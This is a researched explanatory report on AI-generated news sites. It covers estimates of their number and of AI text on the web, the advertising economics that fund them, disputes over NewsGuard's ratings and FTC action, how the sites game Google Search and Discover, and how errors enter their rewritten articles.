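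The two lists also depend on different evidence. Manach doesn't use detectors, which he thinks make too many mistakes in both directions. He checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether that author exists, who is named in the site's legal notice, and which other sites share its registered owner or advertising account. With these clues, he can start from one site and find hundreds of others with the same owner. He can also find sites whose operators are careful enough to get their text past a detector, although a shared owner doesn't prove that a model wrote every site in the group. NewsGuard's analysts have to confirm each site against their criteria, so their list is shorter but each entry is better supported.

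NewsGuard and Pangram both sell products for detecting such sites, so they benefit when the problem looks large and urgent, which may also influence the counts. Even so, the much higher French count suggests that NewsGuard's list of 3,006 sites is too short rather than too long. Outsiders can't check either total without going through the sites themselves.

Comparing the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many sites both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. Neither NewsGuard nor Manach has given the overlap between their lists, so the numbers in this example are invented. If NewsGuard's list had 500 French sites and 400 of them were also on Manach's, his list would contain about 80% of all French sites, and the total would be roughly 18,750. The estimate would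 probably be too low, because both lists are likely to include the most visible sites.

### Figures for the whole web

Newspapers and politicians often quote much larger numbers, such as a third of new web pages. These come from studies that measure AI-written text on the web in general, rather than counting AI-run news sites.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The researchers took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and checked them for AI writing with Open Pangram. In July 2026 it found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the share was 35%.

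Visokay and colleagues also used Common Crawl, but they included every language and corrected for detector errors. Their sample has 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, and they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited.

Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive instead. They sampled English pages that had just been archived for the first time and ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, it classed 35% of these new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers call them "websites", but they sampled individual pages.

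| Study | What the researchers sampled | Unit | Age | Corrected for detector errors? | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Page | Any | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages from the same month | Page | Published since ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Page | Any | Yes | 24% |
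| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Page | New | No | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose, January to July 2026 | Site | New to Common Crawl | No | 20.9% |

**Existing and new pages.** The web still contains many pages from before 2022, so the AI share of all pages is far lower than the share of new ones. Pew Research Center's figures are 10% for all pages in its sample and 35% for those published after ChatGPT's release. These are consistent if about 29% of the sample appeared after the release, because 35% of 29% is 10%. This is only a rough check, since Pew could find publication dates for only 10% to 15% of pages. The 35% therefore comes from 1,500 pages at most, and pages with dates may differ from those without.

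Pew's researchers note that their 35% agrees with the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because the two figures cover different periods. Pew's covers everything published over more than three and a half years, including 2023, when AI-written pages were still fairly rare. Dolezal and colleagues counted only pages that were new in the first half of 2025. If the AI-written share of new pages kept rising through 2026, the two studies should not have produced the same number.

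The 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account count as 18 in a survey of sites, but as up to 290,000 in a survey of pages. A small firm's site with 15 AI-written blog posts counts as much as any one of the 18 in a survey of sites, but adds almost nothing to a survey of pages. Neither method measures how many people read the content.

**Raw and corrected figures**

The hardest gap to explain is between the two studies of existing pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-language pages contain AI text, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams relied mainly on the same free detector and took their pages from the same archive a month apart.

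To make their correction, Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to measure false positives for different kinds of page. They measured sensitivity on test collections of known AI text, leaving out any that Pangram's developers had used for training. Then they combined these error rates in a statistical model and weighted the results to match the mix of pages in the archive. They estimated the overall share at between 22.9% and 24.4%, but this narrow range holds only if the model is right.

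Correcting for detector errors cannot alone explain the gap between Pew's 10% and 32.8%. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which gives a false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues found that its sensitivity was 72.5% for fully AI-written English. With these two rates, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages, far fewer than it caught in any of the English test collections.

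The rest of the difference probably comes from how the teams prepared the pages and where they set the detector's threshold. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and excluded very short pages. Pew used the archive's plain-text version of each page, which normally includes menus and footers, and these may have caused the detector to miss some AI writing. Pew chose its threshold to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs using test texts. Their threshold evidently flags more pages, since it flagged 4.5% of older English-language pages, compared with 1% for Pew's.

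Pew got similar overall shares from the commercial detector and the free one, which casts some doubt on the higher estimate. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial version on pages from before 2022 and on test texts, but not on their pages from 2026. Running it on a few thousand of those would show which team's estimate is closer. Until then, the AI share of existing English pages could be anywhere between a tenth and a third.

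The estimate for other languages, 17.0%, is even less reliable. Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of the AI-written texts in the non-English test collection, so the correction multiplies the number of flagged texts several times. Those test texts came from models of about 2023.

The two teams do agree that the share of AI text is highest on .com addresses and lowest on .edu and .gov, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies. Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest links from other sites, compared with 11.6% of pages from those with the most.

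Four of the five figures in the table depend on detectors from one company, Pangram. Pew, NewsGuard, and Dolezal and colleagues all used them. So did Visokay and colleagues, who added Binoculars for English pages but found it barely better than chance on the web pages in their sample. Pangram also gave Dolezal and colleagues a grant to cover their use of its detector. They say they applied only after choosing the detector, and that the company had no role in the study. The fifth figure, from He and Govindan, comes from a different detector that misses much of the newest AI writing.

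None of the five percentages is a count of AI-run news sites. Many of the AI-written sites that He and Govindan found belonged to businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. The page surveys would also include a newspaper article that a reporter wrote and then tidied up with a chatbot. To estimate the number of AI-run news sites from any of these percentages, researchers would need to know how many sites present themselves as news and how many of those publish without an editor, and a detector cannot measure either.

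## How advertising pays for them

AI-run news sites that make money from their readers usually do so through programmatic advertising, in which software buys and places the adverts, typically in an auction held while the page loads. The owner only has to sign up with a service such as Google's AdSense and paste a few lines of its code into the site's template, without hiring sales staff or speaking to advertisers.

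### From the page to the payment

Suppose a reader who spent last night comparing hotel prices opens the rewritten story about the swimming pool.

1. As the page loads, its code tells an advertising exchange, a marketplace for advertising space, that a space is free. The message normally includes the page's address, the size of the space, the reader's rough location and an identifier for the browser.
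2. The exchange passes the message to programs that buy space for advertisers.
3. Each program checks whether the reader fits one of its campaigns. A hotel chain might offer $7.50 per thousand views, or three quarters of a cent for this one, to reach people who have recently looked at hotels.
4. The highest offer wins, and the hotel advert appears beside the pool story, usually in less than a second.
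5. The hotel chain pays. The companies in between keep their shares, and the rest goes to the site's owner. If they keep a third of the $7.50, the owner gets $5 per thousand views.

These prices are invented, and real sales can involve more companies.

The hotel chain's marketing staff chose a kind of customer and a budget, but nobody there chose the site. Programmatic adverts follow users from site to site, as the technology news outlet DIGIT explains. The staff may later receive a report of where the adverts ran, but a campaign can cover thousands of sites, and a name like Times Business News does not stand out among them. Often an agency buys the adverts, and the brand never looks at the report. Joe Karasin, whose marketing agency specialises in Google Ads, told E-Commerce Times that brands that buy adverts this way can hardly avoid appearing on unsavoury websites.

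### How many readers a site needs

The owner's profit is:

**profit = (page views / 1,000) × revenue per thousand views − costs**

At $5 in advertising revenue per thousand views, the site that 404 Media ordered for $365.63 would recover its cost after about 73,000 views. Brown Brothers Media claims 50 million monthly views, which would bring in $250,000 a month before costs at the same rate.

The $5 is an assumption. Actual rates depend on the readers' country, the subject, the season and the number of adverts on the page, and outsiders cannot see what a particular site earns. NewsGuard's audit of adverts on AI-run news sites did not estimate the sums involved either, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*. The results change a good deal with the rate:

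| Assumed revenue per thousand views | Views needed to recover $365.63 | Monthly revenue from 50 million views |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | about 366,000 | $50,000 |
| $5 | about 73,000 | $250,000 |
| $15 | about 24,000 | $750,000 |

At $1, Brown Brothers Media could pay 25 editors and writers $2,000 a month each but would have nothing left to buy more publications. At $15, it would be very profitable.

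The advertising rate matters less for a small automatic site because its articles cost so little. At $5 per thousand views, one view earns half a cent, which is about the most that an article cost on the site Brewster built for The Wall Street Journal, so a single view pays for the article. At the same rate, Demand Media would have needed 3,000 views to cover a freelancer's $15. Even at $1 per thousand, five views pay for the automatic article. An editor with a small budget has to consider whether enough people will read a story about a council meeting, but the owner of an automatic site loses almost nothing by publishing it.

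The calculation holds only if readers arrive for free. An owner who buys visitors, for example with adverts on social media, pays more as views increase, and profits only if a thousand page views cost less than they earn. Free visits from search engines and news apps are therefore worth much more to these sites than cheaper writing would be.

### Signs of income in the sites' code

In the DeGenTWeb study, He and Govindan looked for signs of income on 10,070 mostly AI-written sites and a random sample of 13,851 others. They fetched up to three pages from each site and searched the pages' code for adverts, payment services and affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. They also used a language model to sort the sites into categories.

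In a sample from Common Crawl, 79.6% of the AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. That count includes businesses that sell their own services, so a plumber with an AI-written blog qualifies even if the blog has no adverts. Among sites found through how-to searches on Bing, the two shares were about the same. The 79.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about advertising, and the particular services that the sites use are more informative.

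| Sign of income | Mostly AI-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic, another entry-level advertising service | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Higher-end advertising companies (Raptive, Mediavine, PubMatic or Sovrn) | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Tools for newsletters and building an audience | 2.3% | 7.1% |

The AI-written sites more often use advertising services that are easy to join, and less often ask readers to subscribe, donate or sign up for a newsletter. He and Govindan conclude that these sites tend to make their money from one-off visits. Someone who arrives from a search, reads half an article and never returns is as valuable to an advertising site as any other visitor, whereas a subscription site needs people who like it enough to come back. An owner who depends on one-off visits therefore has little reason to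 correct a mistake, because the people who read it have already left.

Many of the AI-written sites are new, which may explain part of the gap. They have had little time to gain subscribers or meet the entry requirements of the better advertising companies.

None of these samples is limited to news. The closest category is "editorial", which includes magazines and hobby blogs. Among editorial sites, 4.9% of the AI-written ones had subscription or donation links, compared with 13.3% of the others, so the plumbers' and clinics' sites in the full sample do not account for the difference.

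The researchers found no adverts or affiliate links on 1,506 of the AI-written editorial sites, about half of the category. Some of these probably have adverts that the program missed, such as those that load only after the reader accepts cookies. Others looked like hobby projects about birds or crystals, new sites that had yet to earn anything, or abandoned ones. One seemed to be a demonstration for a company that sells website designs. Many AI-written sites evidently earn nothing from advertising, although it is the best-documented motive for running them.

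### One account, many sites

A site that uses AdSense has an account number in its code that shows who gets paid, even when the site names no owner. Among sites with such a number, 17.3% of the AI-written ones shared it with at least one other site, compared with 8.8% of the rest.

The largest group was the network of 18 lifestyle sites, which had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each. If each post cost half a cent to produce, the roughly 290,000 posts would have cost about $1,450 in total. At $5 in advertising revenue per thousand views, the owner would recover that when the posts averaged one view each. The real costs are unknown, but this estimate may explain why someone would publish thousands of posts on a site with a subject as narrow as eggs.

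The account numbers also connect sites that look unrelated. Fourteen of the 18 sites were built with six different combinations of software, so a search for identical code would have split them into separate groups. Of the 85 groups that He and Govindan identified through shared account numbers or affiliate tags, 24 also contained sites that were not mostly AI-written, so some owners apparently use language models for only part of their business.

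### Which brands' adverts appear

*Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) reports on a NewsGuard audit that covered the United States, Germany, France and Italy in May and June 2023. Analysts examined 217 sites from NewsGuard's list and found 393 programmatic adverts for 141 major brands on 55 of them, about a quarter, according to Marketing Brew's *Ads for blue-chip brands are being served on ‘unreliable’ AI-generated sites* (2023). Google had served more than 90% of the adverts. NewsGuard did not name the brands, but DIGIT reports that they included banks, appliance makers and a European supermarket chain.

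NewsGuard's general manager said the results almost certainly understated the problem, and the way the auction works supports this. The analysts saw only the adverts that had won auctions for their own browsers, and other readers might have seen completely different brands on the same pages. The audit also counted only major brands, so the other 162 sites may have had plenty of adverts for smaller companies. Google's share is less surprising given that Google runs the largest online advertising platform and would probably account for many of the adverts on any small site.

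The figure of 141 brands is still cited, but it describes mid-2023, when the list had 217 sites. In March 2026 NewsGuard said it had "previously reported" the figure for a two-month period, without giving the year, and The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* passed it on. By July 2026 the list was 17 times as long. The number of brands could be much higher now, or lower if advertisers have become more careful.

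More recent evidence consists of individual cases. In November 2024, O'Connor cited adverts for AT&T, Adobe and Grubhub next to the false claim that Haitian migrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. In October 2025, News 24's false Coca-Cola story carried an advert for YouTube, which belongs to Google. These cases show that large companies' adverts still appear on such pages, but not how often or at what cost.

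### Selling links

Some sites have another source of income that doesn't depend on readers. He and Govindan found 32 AI-written sites with the same design and underlying code, each with general articles on a subject such as jewellery, science or lifestyle. None had adverts or affiliate links, but all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links in order to rise in search results.

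If such a link sells for a hypothetical $50, it earns the same as 10,000 views at $5 per thousand. Cutting off advertising would not affect these 32 sites. Only search engines can make their links worthless, by ignoring them.

### Keeping adverts off the sites

An advertiser can use an exclusion list, which names the sites where its adverts must not appear. NewsGuard sells one for AI-run news sites, and advertisers can apply it inside buying platforms such as The Trade Desk. In the hotel example, the buying program would check the page's address against the list at the third step and make no offer.

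Such a list can only include sites that somebody has already found. NewsGuard complained in 2023 that advertisers' lists "clearly have not kept pace with the surge" in AI-run sites, E-Commerce Times reported. NewsGuard's own list had 3,749 sites in July 2026, and an advertiser still using the March version would have missed 743 of them, or about one in five. The owner of a blocked site can also start a new one. The address and hosting for Brewster's site cost $25, which an owner could recover with 5,000 views at the assumed rate.

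An approved-site list instead limits adverts to sites that the advertiser has accepted in advance. This keeps out every new AI-run site, including those that no analyst has found, which makes it the more reliable protection for a brand. But it also keeps out a new local paper with real reporters until someone approves it. The list can also fail when an approved publication changes hands. An advertiser who had approved Space Daily because of its 30 years of publishing would have continued to pay for adverts there after Brown Brothers Media bought it, unless someone reviewed the list.

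Google could do more than any single advertiser, because it served most of the adverts in the audit and knows which account receives each payment. Its publisher rules in 2023 banned adverts on pages with "spammy automatically-generated content", meaning pages that offered nothing original or of sufficient value, according to Euronews (2023). The rule reasonably did not ban all AI writing, but it left Google to judge whether a fluent rewrite of someone else's story was original.

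Google's enforcement seems to have depended on complaints. When MIT Technology Review reporters showed the company adverts on Medical Outline and several other sites, it said it had removed adverts from many of them for "pervasive policy violations", according to *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money*. Adverts were still visible on Medical Outline on 25 June 2023. By that date, NewsGuard had sent Google the details the company had asked for, but it received no further reply before publishing its audit.

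Google also has a financial reason to be slow to act, because it keeps a share of what advertisers pay. Its share from any one small site is presumably trivial to Google, and the cost of reviewing millions of sites may matter more. But Google would not have to review every site individually. Closing the account behind the 18 lifestyle sites would stop AdSense payments to all of them.

### The dispute over private ratings

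An exclusion list reduces the income of every site on it, and a private company decides which sites to list. A wrongly listed outlet may not find out, because the buying programs stop bidding on its ad space and the owner sees only that the adverts pay less. The risk of a wrong listing is greater with NewsGuard's March 2026 service, whose looser criteria omit the oversight test.

Most of the public argument concerns NewsGuard's broader ratings, which score news outlets for reliability. Younes (2024) objected in testimony to the House Small Business Committee in June 2024 that the US government had outsourced censorship to private firms, and named NewsGuard as one of the organisations involved. NewsGuard told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that it had "zero U.S. government funding", which does not rule out earlier funding. The same month, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Consortium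 News, a left-leaning site with a low rating. The judge found too little in the complaint to suggest that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions, and treated the disputed statements as opinion.

The ruling weakens the charge of government censorship, but a lawful outlet can still lose adverts because of a lawful opinion about it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, has accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and giving large left-leaning outlets a "free pass". In its reply, filed in January, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These comparisons are evidence against a crude bias, but NewsGuard chose the pairs itself, so they don't rule out a subtler one. A better test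 would be to have people score a large sample of the outlets' articles without seeing the outlets' names.

The FTC's legal case is about competition. The FTC alleges that from 2018 the big advertising agencies worked through trade associations to impose common "brand safety" standards, according to PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts*. A site owner refused by one hotel chain can look for another advertiser, but may find few left if all the big agencies adopt the same standard. This argument holds even if every rating is accurate.

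In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018. An FTC lawyer later told a court that the order was part of a wider investigation into withholding adverts from "disfavored media", Courthouse News reported. NewsGuard supplied more than 41,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism. The FTC rejected that claim in March, when it refused to withdraw the order.

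On 15 April the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states announced a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The agencies may no longer direct advertisers' money based on views about the accuracy of news reporting or an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. These terms match an earlier condition on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, as U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* explains. The FTC has since proposed a similar order for Havas.

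A list of AI-run news sites isn't based on political views, but a test such as whether a site discloses AI writing could easily count as a journalistic standard. If it does, these agencies cannot apply the list to all their clients as a precaution. Each brand would have to request it, and a brand is unlikely to do so if it doesn't know its adverts run on such sites.

The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records on 16 April, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard continued its lawsuit because the restrictions on the agencies remained. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block them for the time being, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reported that NewsGuard's lawyer argued at the hearing on 6 October that the First Amendment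 restrains the government and protects private companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges pressed him on what harm the FTC's actions had caused. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

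## How the articles reach readers

Almost all readers reach AI-run news sites through a search engine, a feed on their phone or another person who shares an article. The companies that run the search engines and feeds don't publish how much each ranking signal counts, but the main signals are well known.

| Route | What decides which articles appear | What helps a rewriting site |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | How well the page matches the search, links from other sites, and freshness if the subject is in the news | An old address with links, and a page for every wording of a question |
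| Google News | Relevance, freshness and the standing of the outlet | Rewrites that appear soon after the original |
| Google Discover | The reader's searches and activity in other apps, and whether other people tap the article | Trending subjects, alarming headlines and large pictures |
| Other news apps | Which publishers the company accepts, then the reader's interests | Buying a publication that the app already carries |
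| Social media | Who shares the article, and how many people react to it | Headlines that people want to pass on |

When a subject suddenly becomes popular, few pages about it exist. A program can rewrite the first report within minutes, while reporters at another newsroom would still be making phone calls.

Publishing often also helps, because each article is another chance to reach a large audience. Suppose that one article in 1,000 does so. The site that 404 Media ordered, at 53 articles a day, would publish 1,590 in a month. Its chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1,590, or about 80%. 404 Media's own staff, who publish no more than six a day, would have at most about a 16% chance. Their articles may well be more attractive, but each would have to be about nine times as likely to succeed to match the site's chance. At half a cent each, the site's 1,590 articles would cost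 about $8.

### Search results and Google News

The DeGenTWeb study, by He and Govindan, examined Bing's top 20 results for each of 10,000 how-to questions. In 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly AI-written site, and the figure rose to 63.5% when all 20 results were counted. Both figures are probably too low, because the study's program could assess only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared in the results.

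Among sites that reached Bing's top 20 results, the AI-written ones ranked about as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Bing therefore did little to demote these AI-written sites, but the comparison doesn't show how many others it kept out of the top 20, because the sample didn't include them.

These were not news searches, which depend more on freshness and on the outlet, so AI-run news sites could do better or worse there.

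The evidence on Google News comes from early examples and one later count. *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* (Cox, 2024) described several sites that appeared there with reworked versions of other outlets' stories. One, Worldtimetodays.com, copied a piece about Star Wars from the entertainment site Distractify and addressed its readers as "war of stars fans", the kind of mistake the old spinning programs made. The site had also left another outlet's watermark on a picture. 404 Media found that the site's listed author had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours.

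Google replied that it tried to keep spam out of Google News but did not focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article. It also said 404 Media's own stories were missing from Google News because the outlet was new and had a paywall, according to Gizmodo's *Google Sheds Responsibility for AI Sites Dominating Search Results*.

Jean-Marc Manach told Jordaan that by July 2026, a third of the top 120 technology sites in Google News were AI-generated. Manach's list is mostly French, so the figure presumably describes the French edition. Technology news may also be unusually easy to rewrite, since much of it starts as company announcements.

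### Google Discover

Google Discover is the feed of suggested articles in Google's app and on Android phones. People see its suggestions without searching, and no editor checks them. By August 2025, Discover accounted for more than two thirds of the visits Google sent to the biggest news websites, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025). Any page Google has indexed can appear in Discover if it meets the feed's content standards, even if it doesn't come from a news publisher.

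Manach described to Waugh how owners try to get in:

1. They buy an expired address that Google News or Discover used to carry.
2. They install a light page design that loads quickly on phones.
3. They check what is trending on social networks and generate several articles about it, with clickbait headlines and pictures 1,200 pixels wide.
4. They create what they call the "spark" by posting the links in Facebook groups or buying fake clicks, so that the article looks popular to Google's software.

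French specialists sold video tutorials on these methods in 2023 and 2024, which may be why AI-run news sites filled the French market first (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*).

The largest known British case was a false story about new driving licence rules for people over 62. Discover showed it an estimated 41 million times, according to Waugh (2025) in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*. Two false stories about the state pension age were shown more than 10 million times in total. Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, found the stories using Marfeel and Newzdash, two tools that estimate what Discover displays.

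These numbers count appearances in the feed, and far fewer people will have opened the articles. Press Gazette estimated that the owners earned tens of thousands from the stories. At the assumed $5 per thousand views, earning $10,000 would take two million visits. The driving licence story could have drawn all of them if people opened it about one in every 20 times it appeared. That is possible, but nobody has published the real rate.

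Two weeks later, a story about free television licences for people over 60, on a site called mountainbrooksolarproject, was visible to 2.95 million people. There were no plans for such a change. Pangram's detector rated the text as fully AI-generated, and Waugh found the same false story about bus passes on dozens of sites. Real publishers often run stories about pensions and licences, which Coles thinks is why the spammers chose these topics.

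In France, Manach had found by 2025 that Discover recommended more than 75 AI-generated news sites, 15 of which reached its top 50 news sites. Jordaan reports that in July 2026 Manach put AI-generated sites at almost 20% of the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. This may not be a decline from 15 in 50, because the later count includes much lower-ranked sites.

A separate survey found that nearly four in ten French people visit AI-generated news sites and that those over 50 are the most exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information* (2026). The figures come from the audience measurement company Médiamétrie, the publishers' association Le Geste and Manach's outlet, Next. The total counts someone who opened one article by accident the same as a daily reader, so it is a poor measure of how much of people's news comes from these sites.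 Le Geste's members also compete with these sites for readers.

Some readers reach these articles through Wikipedia. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 French sites that Next had listed by November 2026, or about one in nine. Volunteers presumably searched for sources, found fluent articles and cited them, and the links will stay until somebody checks them.

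### Google's spam rules

Google announced three new rules in March 2024, in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*:

- **Scaled content abuse** means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. It replaced a rule against "spammy auto-generated content", as Search Engine Journal explained, so an owner can now break it with human writers too.
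- **Expired domain abuse** means buying a lapsed address and filling it with material of little value in order to profit from its old reputation. Google's examples included a casino site at a former school's address, according to Practical Ecommerce.
- **Site reputation abuse** means placing outside material on a respected site so that it ranks better. Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* gives the example of payday loan reviews on an educational website. Enforcement began in May 2024.

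Google tightened the third rule that November. According to its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), a publisher that moves the offending pages to another established site may break the rule again, but moving them to a new web address with no reputation is much less likely to cause a problem.

Google's rules on expired addresses and outside material do not clearly cover a business like Brown Brothers Media, which bought publications that were still running and published its own articles on them. Only the rule on scaled content clearly applies, and it depends on the owner's purpose, which Google has to infer.

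### What enforcement has achieved

The British stories appeared 20 months after Google announced the rules. Some ran on sites named after a high school and a coastal events business, and Coles believed the owners had bought lapsed web addresses. If so, these were clear cases of expired domain abuse. A Google spokesperson told Waugh that the company's systems kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and kept Search "99% spam-free". The 99% figure applies only to Search, and Google decides what counts as spam. In November 2025 the company promised a fix for Discover.

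Discover's limited use of Search's rankings was one weakness. In December 2025, Andy Almeida of Google's Trust and Safety team showed a slide that described "minimal alignment to search ranking" as a tool against new kinds of abuse, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Discover now less aligned with search rankings*. Almeida told Search Engine Roundtable (2025) that Google wanted Discover to show smaller publishers that might not rank well in Search. But opening the feed to unknown publishers also opens it to sites on recently bought web addresses.

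In February 2026, Google released an update only for Discover, meant to reduce clickbait and favour original articles from sites with expertise in their subject (Google, 2026). It applied first to English-language users in the United States, so Manach's French count in July is not a fair test of it.

Google also released updates against spam in March, June, August and September 2026, but their effect is hard to judge. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed* (2026), Google would not disclose what share of searches the March update affected, and that update did not address site reputation abuse. After the August update, the search consultancy GSQi examined a shopping site that had vanished from the results for more than 14,000 queries. A detector rated the long texts at the bottom of the site's pages as almost certainly AI-written. Case studies like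 this show that some sites lose nearly all their visibility in search, but they can't establish how many others the updates miss.

The clearest action against AI-run news sites came on the night of 3 November 2026, when Google removed nine French ones from Discover. They had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). These details deserve some caution because the article summarises a report by Next, and Le Fil IA labels its articles as machine-written and publishes them without a human reading them first.

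According to that account, three of the nine belonged to the magazine group Reworld Media. Another four ran under the web addresses of two established newspapers, Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, and were produced by the newspapers' contractor. In an email to one publisher, Google cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, which means showing Google's software a different page from the one readers see. The publishers must thoroughly rework their content before they can ask for a review.

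Nine sites are a tiny part of a list of 20,000, but visibility in Discover is so concentrated that removing a few large sites matters more than removing thousands with almost no readers. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reported on 4 December that Discover now uses Search's signals against low-quality AI content and has an eligibility check. It is too early to measure the result.

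### Quality or authorship

Google says its policy applies to content made to manipulate rankings "regardless if it's produced by humans or AI". This approach is sensible, though limited. A ban on AI writing would have removed AP's accurate earnings reports but left a content farm with human writers untouched.

Publishers object that Google doesn't enforce its own quality standards, and that this hurts them. The News Media Coalition complained in 2025 about thousands of AI-generated sites that exploited Google's platforms for advertising money. Coles wants Google either to show only trusted publishers in Discover or to filter much more strictly for accuracy. A list of trusted publishers would probably work, but it would shut out new outlets with real reporters, such as 404 Media in its first months. A waiting period for newly registered or revived web addresses would do less harm, and Google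 could apply it without judging whether AI wrote the text.

Google's guidance has since moved closer to the publishers' view. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* that Google now tells site owners to check AI-generated content by hand, including titles and picture descriptions, before it goes online. This check resembles NewsGuard's oversight test and is just as hard for outsiders to verify.

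Readers can also choose outlets to see more often in Google's Top Stories, as Zaidi describes in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. This feature mainly helps people who already know which outlets to trust.

### What the original outlet loses

A rewritten article gets past search engines' duplicate filters and competes with the original as if it were a second report. In the swimming pool example, the local paper's story may be behind a paywall, while the copy is free and has a headline that matches what people type. The copy's wording may also help. In experiments cited by He and Govindan, search systems based on neural networks ranked AI-written text above human text, although systems that match words did not. In Discover, the copy takes a place in the feed that another article could have had.

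It is much harder to show how many visits publishers lose this way. Publishers have reported large falls in traffic, but these also have other causes. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google has begun to replace some publishers' links in Discover with AI-written summaries, and had already moved posts from X and YouTube ahead of their articles. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Search Reduces Media Traffic and Revenue, Prompting Publisher Backlash* (2026), lists USA Today, Politico and Reuters among the companies that lost visits to summaries in search. A reader who stops at Google's summary visits neither the original article nor the copy, so an outlet's total losses cannot show how many visits went to copies.

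If Discover filled the gap left by the French removals with other outlets' articles, in proportion to how often each outlet already appeared, a rough estimate is that each would have appeared about 2% more often. This gain is small compared with the losses that publishers attribute to summaries, but magazines about homes or retirement, which competed directly with the nine sites, may have gained much more. French publishers could check this by comparing their Discover traffic before and after 3 November. They would have only about a week of clean data after the removals, because Google began another broad ranking update on 10 November.

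## How accurate the articles are

Nobody has measured how often articles on AI-run news sites are wrong. The evidence comes from individual errors that somebody noticed, a study of newspapers that use AI, and experiments in which language models rewrite texts.

An error can get into a rewritten article in at least five ways. The examples here are invented and use the swimming pool story.

| How the error enters | What it would look like in the pool story |
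|---|---|
| The program copies a false source | The closure was a joke on a satirical website |
| A detail changes in rewriting | "May close in June" becomes "will close in June" |
| Separate people or events merge | One councillor gets the other's opinions |
| The model invents a missing fact | The copy quotes a swimmer whom nobody interviewed |
| A correction never reaches the copy | The local paper fixes the closing date, but the copy keeps the old one |

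### Copied, changed and merged

On 6 November 2023, according to Soch Fact Check, Global Village Space, the Pakistani site that had left chatbot messages in its articles, reported that the psychiatrist of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had killed himself and left a letter blaming Netanyahu. NewsGuard's *AI-Generated Site Sparks Viral Hoax Claiming the Suicide of Netanyahu’s Purported Psychiatrist* found no trace of such a psychiatrist and concluded that the site appeared to have used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010. Full Fact's *Claim Benjamin Netanyahu’s psychiatrist took his own life* points out that the blog behind the original describes its content as "News, Commentary and Satire". A program that copies only an article's text misses such labels, so a model can rewrite satire accurately and still produce false news.

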